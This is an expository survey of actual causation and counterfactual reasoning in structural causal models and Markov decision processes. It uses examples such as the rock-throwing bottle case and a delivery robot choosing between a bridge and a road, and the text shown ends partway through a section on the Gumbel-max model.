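# Actual causation and counterfactual explanation of agent behaviour in probabilistic models

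## What an actual cause is, and how an agent's decisions are modelled

Actual causation relates a particular event to a particular outcome it brought about, while general causation relates kinds of event. "Fast driving on wet roads causes crashes" is a general claim, which can be tested against accident statistics. "The driver's speed caused this crash" is a claim of actual causation, and someone who accepts the general claim can still deny it, perhaps because a tyre burst. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, remarks that scientists are perhaps most concerned with general causes, while actual causes matter in legal cases.

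The difference between what tends to cause an event and what caused it in a particular case matters for machines that act on their own. A delivery robot, a driving system or a program that recommends drug doses takes a series of actions, and what happens after each one depends partly on chance. If the robot falls, its designers may know from ten thousand trials that fast walking raises the risk of a fall, but still not know whether it caused this one, since the robot might have fallen at any speed. Stating the question precisely requires two pieces of theory. The first is the account of actual causation that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl began to publish in 2001, which is based on structural causal models. The second is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance.

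### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a fixed equation that computes its value from other variables and from noise. The noise consists of unobserved variables, called exogenous, whose values are determined outside the model and are its only source of randomness. The variables with equations are called endogenous. In Halpern's notation, a model M is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V and the values each can take, and F assigns to each endogenous variable X a function of the other variables. A context is one full setting u of the exogenous variables.

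The textbook example is a forest fire, where L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. A single noise variable takes one of four values, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1), which determine whether the match drops and whether the lightning strikes. The equation for FF is FF = max(L, MD) if either source is enough to burn the forest, and FF = min(L, MD) if the wood is so wet that a fire needs both.

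The equations are deterministic. In the context (1, 1), for example, the forest burns for certain in either version. Randomness enters only through a probability distribution over contexts, which the equations pass on to the other variables. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) sets out this construction formally. Halpern also considers only acyclic models, in which the variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Solving the equations in that order gives each variable exactly one value in each context.

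An intervention sets a variable X from outside by replacing its equation with the constant X = x, while the context and all other equations stay the same. The formula [X ← x]φ means that φ holds after this change. In the context (1, 1), after the intervention MD ← 0, the forest still burns in the version where either source is enough, but not in the version that needs both. The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program, so setting FF to 1 by intervention does not make lightning strike.

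Halpern and Pearl (2005) argue in *Causes and Explanations* that using a model with causal equations to find causes is not circular. The equations hold generic knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start fires, and the definition of actual cause applies this knowledge to one fully described case. The modeller still has to choose which variables are endogenous, because only those can be causes. If a model treats oxygen as a background condition, oxygen can't count as a cause of the fire. Someone investigating fires on Mount Everest might well want to make it endogenous.

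### Markov decision processes, policies and runs

A Markov chain moves between states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. For example, a walking robot can be steady, slipping or fallen. From steady, it stays steady with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1. From slipping, it recovers to steady with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. Once fallen, it stays down. A robot that starts steady therefore has a 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 probability of being in the fallen state after two transitions.

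A Markov decision process adds choice. The agent picks an action in each state, and the probability of the next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends on both the state s and the action a. Let the steady robot walk slowly, with a 0.1 chance of slipping, or fast, with a 0.3 chance. Let the slipping robot brace, with a 0.2 chance of falling, or stride on, with a 0.6 chance. (Most applications also attach a numerical reward to states and actions, which the agent tries to collect. The definition of an actual cause makes no use of it.)

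A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its action. It may be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between slow and fast when it is steady, and always braces when it is slipping. Fixing the policy turns the decision process back into a Markov chain. In this example, the probability of moving from steady to slipping is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

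A run is one realised sequence of states and actions. Under this policy, the run "steady, fast, slipping, brace, fallen" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.03. Claims about general causation in such a model compare probabilities. For example, walking fast raises the probability of a slip from 0.1 to 0.3. Claims about actual causation concern a particular run, such as whether the fast step caused the fall in the run above.

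### The but-for test and the rock-throwing case

Lawyers have long asked whether the outcome would have occurred but for the event. David Hume had the idea in 1748, when he described a cause as an object such that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In a structural causal model the test is exact. The event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ in context u if both happened and some other value x′ exists for which

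(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ,

that is, setting X to x′ in the same context removes the outcome. Sometimes no single event passes and several together do. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, accordingly state the test for sets: a but-for cause is a minimal set of events without which the outcome would not have happened. When the forest needs both lightning and match to burn, each is a but-for cause. When either is enough, neither is, but the pair is.

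The standard counterexample to the but-for test comes from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken even if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw fails the test, yet people still say that she broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption: one potential cause produces the effect before another can.

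Applying the but-for test to sets of events instead of single events does not fix it. The two throws together are a but-for cause, but Billy's throw then counts as much as Suzy's, even though Billy did not break anything. The same problem arises when a robot slips on one wet tile but would have slipped on the next anyway.

### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern's 2015 definition keeps the but-for test but changes the conditions under which it applies the test. Let X be a set of endogenous variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three clauses hold.

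- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There are a set W of endogenous variables and an alternative setting x′ of X such that, where w\* denotes the values that W actually takes in context u, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ. Some variables exist that one can freeze at their actual values so that changing X then removes the outcome.
- **AC3.** No proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this clause, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire whenever dropping the cigarette did.

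The frozen variables W, at their actual values, are the contingency. If W is empty, AC2 is the plain but-for test.

To apply the definition to the bottle, we need a model that records whose rock hit. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy, respectively, throw, SH and BH be 1 if their respective rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit), and BS = SH ∨ BH. In the actual context, both children throw.

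| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, Billy's miss held fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw satisfies all three conditions, so it is an actual cause of the bottle breaking. AC1 holds because ST = 1 and BS = 1 in the first row. The but-for test fails because setting ST to 0 with nothing frozen gives the second row, where Billy's rock breaks the bottle instead. AC2 still holds because the contingency can include BH, whose actual value is 0 since Billy's rock hit nothing. With BH frozen at 0, setting ST to 0 gives the third row, where the bottle survives. AC3 holds because the candidate is a single event, and changing nothing would leave the bottle broken.

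Billy's throw is not a cause. Setting BT to 0 gives the fourth row, and holding any other variables at their actual values makes no difference, because Suzy's rock still hits. Billy's throw can't be part of a larger cause either. Any set of events whose change would prevent the shattering must include Suzy's throw or Suzy's hit (or, trivially, the shattering itself). Each of these satisfies AC2 on its own, so AC3 rules out any larger set that contains it. Woydt and colleagues, whose algorithm lists every actual cause in a model, likewise find two causes of the shattering, Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

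The contingency may look contrived, because in it Billy's accurate throw misses a bottle that nothing else has touched. Halpern defends it by saying that it follows the way people argue. When people are asked why they blame Suzy, they point to something that actually happened, namely that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not.

The verdict depends on having BH in the model. With only ST, BT and BS and the equation BS = ST ∨ BT, the two children are interchangeable, and under the modified definition the only cause is both throws together. Halpern and Pearl conclude more generally that anyone who claims one event preempted another needs a variable that would have had a different value if the other event had caused the outcome. In a trial for a shooting, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

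Such a variable need not specify who did what. Halpern and Pearl also model the example with variables indexed by time, where H₁, H₂ and H₃ record whether a rock hits at each moment and BS₁, BS₂ and BS₃ record whether the bottle is shattered by then. A rock thrown at moment i hits if the bottle was still whole at moment i − 1. No rock hits at moment 2, when Billy throws, so H₂ is actually 0. Holding it at that value again makes Suzy's throw the cause under the modified definition. Time-indexed variables suit agents well because a run of a Markov decision process is also a list of what held at successive moments.

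### How the three definitions differ

The 2015 definition is the third of its line. All three share AC1 and AC3 and differ in which contingencies AC2 admits.

The original definition, from an earlier paper also called *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2001), allowed the variables in W to take any values, including values they did not actually have. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, one may suppose that Billy never threw. Without a further restriction, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because one could suppose that Suzy never threw. A second condition rules this out. It requires that the outcome still occur when X has its actual value and W has its imagined values, even if any of the remaining variables are restored to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because, if Suzy does not throw and BH is restored to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays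 whole even though Billy throws.

The updated definition of 2005 still allows imagined values but tightens the second condition, so that the outcome must also occur when only some of the variables in W take their imagined values. The modified definition allows only actual values. This makes the second condition redundant, because setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.

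Halpern runs the definitions through stock cases from the literature.

| Case and candidate cause | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle: Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Bottle: Billy's throw | no | no | no |
| Fire, either source enough: lightning | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Prisoner: loading the gun that nobody fired | cause | no | no |
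| River: the smaller polluter, 80 kg lethal | depends | depends | no |

The prisoner case prompted the first revision of the definition. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C both loads and fires a second gun: D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death because we can imagine that B shot and C did not, in which case the prisoner dies only if A loaded the gun. The updated definition rules this out because if only C is changed and B keeps its actual value, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun.

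In the river case, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Only A's dumping is a but-for cause. Under the two older definitions, whether B's dumping is also a cause depends on how much A could have dumped. It is not a cause if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is if A could also have dumped 50, because 50 kilograms would kill the fish only with B's 60 added. Under the modified definition, B's dumping is not a cause whatever A's options were. That seems a clear improvement, although Halpern notes that in law one would typically want to treat B as a contributor, and suggests handling such cases with a separate measure of blame.

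A theorem in the same paper shows that if X = x is part of a cause of φ under the modified definition, then X = x by itself is a cause of φ under both the original and the updated ones. The proof picks one member of a modified cause with several members and uses the changed values of the others as the contingency. Changing the chosen member then changes the outcome. The outcome cannot have changed while that member kept its actual value, because the others would then have been a cause without it, contrary to AC3. In the forest where either source is enough, the modified cause is lightning together with the match. If the match is not lit, whether the forest burns depends on lightning alone. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) adds, citing Halpern's book, that any part of an updated cause is a cause under the original definition. The modified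 definition is thus the strictest and the original the most permissive. The converse implications fail, as the last two rows of the table show. Any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three definitions.

Caltais and colleagues also show how much the older definitions depend on a modeller's choice of intermediate variables. They study fault trees, diagrams that break a system's failure down into component failures joined by AND and OR. In their example, a canal lock in Utrecht fails to open for migrating fish if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to raise the alarm. In one scenario, the electricity fails and the public does not ring, but the operator is at work. Under the original definition, the public's silence is a cause of the failure. It is no longer a cause if the model includes a variable for "the alarm fails", even though this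 variable doesn't change when the lock opens. They prove that, under the modified definition, whether a basic component failure is a cause depends only on which combinations of these failures bring the system down.

That stability holds for fault trees, which contain no negation. The rock-throwing model has a negation in the equation for Billy's hit, and adding the variable for that hit changed the verdict.

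### Normality

All three definitions give counterintuitive answers in some cases. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim lives. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so the equations have the same form as in the forest example where either source is enough. The two older definitions therefore make the antidote a cause of survival, and the modified one makes it part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Most people would say that the antidote did nothing. Halpern takes a harder variant from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which the assassin adds poison only *because* the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies. All three definitions therefore make the antidote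 a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Other cases in which agents react to one another raise similar objections.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, respond by adding a normality ranking to the model. A world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, and s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′, though some pairs of worlds may not be comparable. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. Each application of AC2 produces a witness, the world in which the outcome fails to occur, and a candidate counts as a cause only if some witness is at least as normal as the actual world. A world with poisoned coffee and no antidote does not meet that standard, so the bodyguard is no longer a cause. The ranking also grades causes by their most normal witness.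 When a professor and an administrative assistant take the last two pens in an office where only assistants may take them, the resulting shortage depends equally on both. Experimental subjects mostly blamed the professor, which fits the ranking because the world in which the professor obeys the rule is the more normal witness. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock add that people who agree on the equations may still disagree on the causes because they rank worlds differently. Halpern acknowledges in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that a modeller can therefore make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world above all its witnesses. For example, Suzy's throw remains a cause of the bottle breaking only if the world in which Billy's accurate rock misses an untouched bottle is ranked at least as normal as the actual world.

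Researchers still don't agree on a final definition. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and Park and colleagues describe two decades of proposals and counterexamples that still continue. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several rivals, including accounts in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of events that suffices for the outcome, and a 2025 extension by Sander Beckers to models with nondeterministic equations. New algorithms still commonly use the modified definition, partly because it is simple and partly because it takes less computation than its predecessors.

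### Knowing the equations and the noise

In every case so far, the story supplied the equations and the context. Halpern and Pearl explicitly take both as given, assume that all the relevant events are known, and ask only which of those events are the causes. According to Park and colleagues, the Halpern-Pearl definitions and Beckers's assume that the actual and imagined worlds share the same value u of the noise, and that one set of structural equations governs both what people observe and what would follow from an intervention. They argue that the definitions have no basis where either assumption fails.

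Someone investigating an agent's run usually knows neither the equations nor the noise values. One step of the walking robot can be written as next state = f(state, action, U), where U is the noise. In one candidate model, U is uniform between 0 and 1, and the steady robot slips if U is below 0.1 when it walks slowly or below 0.3 when it walks fast. This reproduces the probabilities of the decision process exactly. If the robot walks fast and slips with U = 0.2, a slow step would have kept it steady, so its choice of speed is a but-for cause of the slip and therefore an actual cause under all three definitions. If U was 0.05, it would have slipped at either speed, so the choice is not a cause. The record of the run shows only that U was below 0.3, which isn't enough to tell whether the choice was a cause. The problem grows in longer runs because each step has its own noise.

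The equation was a guess. The decision process specifies the numbers 0.1 and 0.3, but many other equations give the same two numbers and imply different answers about which of the robot's slips on fast steps a slow step would have prevented.

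## Why transition probabilities do not settle what would have happened

The thresholds for the walking robot are one example of a general construction. Any Markov decision process can be rewritten so that all its randomness comes from the noise, but different ways of rewriting it can give very different answers about what would have happened in the same run.

### From a run to a causal setting

Buesing and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, wrote decision processes as structural causal models so that an agent could learn from how its past experience would have gone under other actions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extended the translation to several agents and used it to look for actual causes. For a single agent that sees the state, the equations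 are

S₀ = f₀(U₀), Aₜ = g(Sₜ, Vₜ), Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ₊₁),

where all the noise variables U and V are independent of one another. V carries the randomness of the policy and drops out if the policy is deterministic.

Such functions always exist. One way to construct them is to list the possible next states in a fixed order, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length P(s′ | s, a), one for each state, and draw U uniformly from that interval. The next state is the one whose piece contains U. The same method turns π(a | s) into a function for the action.

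A context now specifies the noise values at every step, so it determines exactly one run. The model and the context together form a causal setting, to which the three clauses of Halpern's definition apply directly. We can ask what would have happened under a different action at time t by intervening on Aₜ in the same context.

### Infer, change, recompute

An investigator has the run but not the context, so one more step comes first. Pearl calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction.

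1. Infer the noise. Discard every noise value that would not have produced the run, and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.
2. Change the action, by replacing its equation with a constant.
3. Recompute the run, drawing the noise from the distribution that step 1 produced.

In the run "steady, fast, slipping, brace, fallen", would the robot still have fallen if its first step had been slow? We keep the earlier thresholds for a slip, 0.1 when slow and 0.3 when fast, and assume that a slipping robot that braces falls if U₂ is below 0.2. Because the robot slipped and then fell, U₁ was below 0.3 and U₂ was below 0.2. A slow first step would still have led to a slip if U₁ was below 0.1, which has probability 1/3 given the run. The robot would then have braced and, with the same U₂, fallen. If U₁ was 0.1 or more, it would have stayed steady after the first step, and a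 steady robot can't fall in a single transition. So it would have fallen with probability 1/3.

A robot that starts a new run with a slow step and then follows the same policy falls within two transitions with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. This is an interventional probability, the chance of an outcome if the agent takes an action in a new run, regardless of past runs. The figure of 1/3 is a counterfactual probability, the chance that this particular run would have had a given outcome under another action. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe the first kind as forward-looking and the second as retrospective. The two probabilities differ here because the fall is evidence of bad luck at both steps, and the counterfactual run is computed with that same luck.

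The inheritance works only if the equations contain no randomness. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) shows the problem with an example equivalent to a fair coin that has landed heads. If the coin's equation is itself random, step 1 has no noise to infer and step 3 tosses the coin again. Someone who saw heads and changed nothing would then conclude that the coin shows heads with probability 1/2.

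### The bridge and the road

A delivery robot can cross a bridge, where it fails with probability 0.4, or take a road, where it fails with probability 0.3. It takes the bridge and fails. Would it have arrived if it had taken the road?

Three causal models reproduce both probabilities exactly.

With a *shared draw*, one uniform number U decides the outcome on both routes. The robot fails on the bridge if U < 0.4 and on the road if U < 0.3. Gusts of wind could work like this if the routes differ only in that the road tolerates stronger gusts. Since the robot failed on the bridge, U was below 0.4. The robot would have arrived by road if U was also at least 0.3, which has probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 given the failure.

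With *independent draws*, each route has its own random number, as when loose planks stop robots on the bridge and unrelated traffic stops them on the road. The failure on the bridge then carries no information about the road, so the answer is 0.7.

With *opposed draws*, the robot fails on the bridge if U < 0.4 and on the road if U ≥ 0.7. A parade that blocks at most one of the two routes would have this effect. If the robot failed on the bridge, the probability that it would have succeeded on the road is therefore 1.

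| Model | Both routes fail | Only the bridge fails | Only the road fails | Neither fails | Would have arrived by road, given the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draw | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Independent draws | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| Opposed draws | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

In every row, the two columns where the bridge fails add up to 0.4, and the two where the road fails add up to 0.3.

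The table also shows how to find the limits for any pair of probabilities. Let a be the probability of failure on the route taken, b the probability of failure on the other, and r the probability that both would fail in the same context. The robot fails on its own route with probability a, and in a − r of the cases it would have succeeded on the other. The counterfactual probability of success is therefore (a − r)/a, or 1 − r/a. The decision process fixes a and b but leaves r open. It can't exceed a or b. Nor can it fall below 0 or below a + b − 1, because the probability that at least one route fails is a + b − r, which is at most 1. Putting in the extreme values of r gives

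max(0, 1 − b/a) ≤ P(success on the other route | failure) ≤ min(1, (1 − b)/a).

For a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, the limits are 0.25 and 1. Every value in between is also possible, because a model can use the shared draw with some probability and the opposed draws otherwise.

In any one context, the choice of the bridge was a but-for cause of the failure exactly when the robot would have arrived by road. The probability that it was a but-for cause can therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Halpern's modified definition doesn't narrow this range, because this small model has no intermediate variables to hold fixed. A court that asks whether the choice of the bridge more likely than not made the difference would answer no under the shared draw and yes under the other two models.

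### Why more runs do not help

Suppose that engineers send the robot over the bridge n times and see k failures, and send it down the road m times and see j failures. The probability of any particular record of this kind is

aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ bʲ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ.

The number r does not appear in it. Each possible record has the same probability under all three models, so no record can distinguish between them, however long it is and however carefully the engineers randomise the routes. A million runs would be enough to estimate 0.4 and 0.3 to about three decimal places, but r could still be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Each run shows the effect of its noise on only one route, and learning r would require sending the same robot both ways on the same occasion.

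*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty is about the transition probabilities, which engineers estimate from a finite number of runs. Causal uncertainty is about which of the structural causal models that fit those probabilities is correct, and it remains even when the probabilities are known exactly.

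The models give the same averages. Under the shared draw, a quarter of the robots that failed by bridge would have arrived by road, as would all of those that arrived by bridge. Weighting by how often the bridge fails and succeeds gives 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7, the interventional probability of arriving by road. Under the opposed draws, all of the robots that failed by bridge would have arrived by road, but only half of those that arrived by bridge, and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 is again 0.7. Oberst and Sontag prove the general result for policies, that the average counterfactual reward over observed runs equals the new policy's expected reward. Someone deciding which route to recommend tomorrow can therefore ignore r, which matters only for working out which of yesterday's failures the road would have prevented.

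With more than two outcomes, the counterfactual answer can depend on the order in which the model lists them. In an example by Oberst and Sontag, four next states have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The run reached state 2. If the interval recipe lists the states as 1, 2, 3, 4, the noise must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, so the alternative would certainly have led to state 3. If the recipe lists them as 1, 2, 4, 3, the noise must have been in the same interval, but the alternative would certainly have led to state 4. Both models reproduce all eight probabilities.

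The freedom grows quickly with the size of the process. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) let each value of the noise stand for one complete function from state-action pairs to next states. A causal model then assigns a probability to each function. The counterfactual probability of a transition is the total probability of the functions that produce both the observed transition and the imagined one, divided by the probability of the observed one. The bridge example has only four such functions, one for each of the middle columns of the table. A process with three states and two actions in each has six state-action pairs and 3⁶ = 729 functions, but its transition probabilities impose only twelve independent constraints, besides the requirement that the functions' probabilities sum to 1. An investigator can add assumptions that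 single out one model, such as the Gumbel-max model, or compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all models that fit the transition probabilities.

### When the noise is on record

One reply is that noise often represents something physical, which someone may have measured. Suppose that gusts above 60 kilometres an hour stop the robot on the bridge, gusts above 70 stop it on the road, and nothing else stops it on either. The shared draw is then the correct model, and a wind gauge reading is enough to work out what would have happened on the other route. Taking the road would have saved the delivery in a gust of 65 kilometres an hour, but not in one of 80.

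Partial records also help, though less. Suppose that half of all days are windy, whichever route the robot takes. On windy days it fails on the bridge with probability 0.7 and on the road with probability 0.5, and on calm days it fails on either with probability 0.1. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, but for a failure on a windy day the limits are now 1 − 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.29 and 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71. Even if nobody noted the wind on the day of the failure, the upper limit drops from 1 to 0.75. This is because the two failure probabilities on windy days add up to 1.2, so both routes must fail together on at least 20% of those days, which makes r at least 0.1 overall. More runs without wind records could not have narrowed the limits. The improvement came from recording a new variable that affects the outcome on both routes and is not affected by the choice of route.

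An engineer can store a simulator's random seed and rerun the program with a different action. This gives a definite answer, but the answer may reflect only how the programmer wrote the sampling code. A simulator that uses the interval recipe would give state 3 or state 4 in Oberst and Sontag's example depending on the order in which the code lists the states. The rerun shows what that program would have output, but it is evidence about a real robot only if the simulator's random numbers represent something that a different action would not have changed.

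A record of how the environment reacted also covers only the action taken, not the alternatives. That is enough for definitions that never compare the run with an alternative. *A Logic of Actual Cause for Nondeterministic Domains* (Rostamigiv, Khan and colleagues) gives such a definition, splitting each event into the agent's action and the environment's reaction. The direct cause of an effect is the event that made it true for good, and earlier events are indirect causes if they made the direct cause possible or effective. In the paper's example, a robot moves from location 0 through two risky locations, 1 and 2, to location 3, and entering either risky location may leave it vulnerable to interference. If the log shows that the robot became vulnerable on entering location 2, that move is the direct cause. The move into location 1 is an indirect cause because it made the move into location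 2 possible.

If the log omits the reactions, Rostamigiv and colleagues ask what holds across all the reactions that could have produced the effect. The move into location 1 certainly caused the vulnerability, either directly or by making the next move possible. The move into location 2 only possibly caused it, because the robot may already have been vulnerable. This analysis uses no probabilities and does not address whether a different route would have been safer.

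### The dispute over hidden facts

Putting all chance into the noise leaves the definition of an actual cause unchanged, and probability then measures only an investigator's ignorance of the context. But this assumes that the equation for the next state has a value for every action, including those never taken. The context of the failed bridge crossing therefore already fixes how the road journey would have ended, and the figures 0.25, 0.7 and 1 become competing estimates of that outcome, which nobody can observe.

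*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) traces a dispute about this assumption between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid over the past 25 years. Pearl holds that one can always make a probabilistic model deterministic by adding unobserved variables, such as each patient's physiology and history in a medical study. Dawid replies that in many cases no real property plays this role, and that the extra variable is then just a label for "would have recovered if treated". If a radioactive decay determines whether a barrier on the road opens, and the robot never went near the barrier, Dawid would see no reason to believe there is a fact about whether it would have opened. He concludes that counterfactuals are meaningless in such cases and that decisions don't need them.

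Beckers agrees with Dawid on the missing variables and argues that they can be missing even in a deterministic world. Let X take the values 1, 2 and 3, let Y equal X, and suppose that nothing in the world is finer-grained than X. A coarser model replaces X with a variable Z that records only whether X is 1. In this model, Y is 2 or 3 by chance when X is not 1. To make Y deterministic again, one must add a variable W with at least two values. Beckers requires every combination of values of Z and W to describe a real and distinct state of affairs. The state X = 1 would then divide into several states, one for each value of W, which contradicts the assumption that nothing is finer-grained than X.

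Beckers argues against the obvious solution of discarding Z and using X, on the grounds that no one has given criteria for choosing variables without presupposing the desired result, and that no one has defined a mapping to finer variables for many useful concepts, such as inflation or civil war. This argument is more persuasive for economies than for robots, because robot designers can often measure wheel slip or motor current and replace a coarse variable with a better one.

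### Nondeterministic causal models

One can also keep counterfactuals without deterministic equations. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) lets an equation return a set of possible values. Suppose a patient dies untreated, and she was certain to die without treatment but might or might not have recovered with it. In a structural causal model, the context determines either that she would have recovered with treatment or that she would not have. In Beckers's model, neither claim is true, because she might or might not have recovered.

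A probabilistic version attaches a probability to each possible value. In a counterfactual, an equation gives the same result as in the actual run if its inputs have the same values as in that run. Otherwise, the ordinary probabilities apply. For the failed bridge crossing, the probability of arriving by road is therefore 0.7. If the walking robot that fell had taken a slow first step, it would have slipped with probability 0.1. If it had slipped, it would have been slipping and bracing, as in the actual run, and so would certainly have fallen. The probability of a fall is 0.1, compared with 1/3 in the threshold model and 0.02 for a fresh attempt.

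Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, objects to carrying over actual results in this way. If a coin toss happened to produce a good decision, the rule makes it true that tossing the coin leads to a good decision, and a government that relied on this would adopt coin-tossing as a policy. Beckers had already criticised an earlier version of this theory for confusing a counterfactual about the toss that took place with a prediction about the next one. Beckers seems right about explaining a past run, but Barbero's objection is a good reason not to use such counterfactuals for planning.

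In a later paper, Beckers proves that, for a single imagined change, the rule gives the same answers as a structural causal model with a separate, independent draw for every combination of inputs. Galhotra and Halpern got the same answers by assuming this independence directly. The rule in effect selects one model from the whole range. The justification is that if a model includes every cause, a failure on the bridge can't provide any further information about the road. Dawid had also suggested this independence for models that contain all the relevant factors.

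*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) compares a gun with one bullet in six chambers to a gun with one bullet in seven. The player spins the cylinder before firing, and no characteristic of the player predicts the result. If the two guns' spins are independent, someone who dies using the six-chamber gun would have survived with the seven-chamber gun with probability 6/7. If the outcomes instead come from a shared draw, in which the seven-chamber gun kills only people whom the six-chamber gun would also have killed, that probability is just 1/7. It is hard to see what could justify a shared draw when there are two separate spins.

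Few robots operate in conditions where independence holds. Galhotra and Halpern warn that assuming it is inappropriate when a hidden factor affects the outcome under several actions. In the example with windy and calm days, independence holds at best within each kind of weather. Failures on the bridge happen mostly on windy days, when the road is dangerous too. After such a failure, the probability that the robot would have arrived by road is therefore 0.55, not the 0.7 given by a model that leaves out the wind and assumes independence. Beckers accepts that the method is useful only where one can establish that no cause is missing, and names computer programs and manufacturing processes as the main candidates. A robot's software may meet this condition, but not the weather on its route.

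Halpern's definition needs modification for these models because its second clause requires a change that removes the outcome, and here the same change may or may not remove it. If the change must remove the outcome in every possible continuation, choosing the bridge did not cause the failure, since the road might have failed too. If one continuation without the failure is enough, choosing the bridge was a cause, even if the road would have failed 99 times in 100. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, therefore develops a new account, in which investigators use claims of actual causation to test whether the true model is among those they consider plausible. The account covers which outcomes are possible, and Beckers leaves its extension to probabilities for future work.

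## Choosing a causal mechanism, or bounding over all of them

If the robot that failed on the bridge had taken the road instead, its chance of arriving could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1, given the transition probabilities. Some researchers choose one mechanism, meaning an equation for the next state and a distribution for its noise. Others compute bounds on the chance of arriving over every mechanism that fits the transition probabilities.

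### The Gumbel-max model

Most work that commits to one mechanism uses the Gumbel-max model of Oberst and Sontag. It gives each possible next state s its own noise variable Gₛ and sets

Sₜ₊₁ = argmaxₛ { log P(s | Sₜ, Aₜ) + Gₛ }.

The noise variables are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, which one can produce by computing −log(−log U) for U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each state's score is the logarithm of its transition probability plus its noise, and the state with the highest score comes next. Each state is therefore chosen with exactly its transition probability. The formula was already a well-known way of drawing samples, and Oberst and Sontag treated it as a causal mechanism in which the noise stays the same when the action changes.

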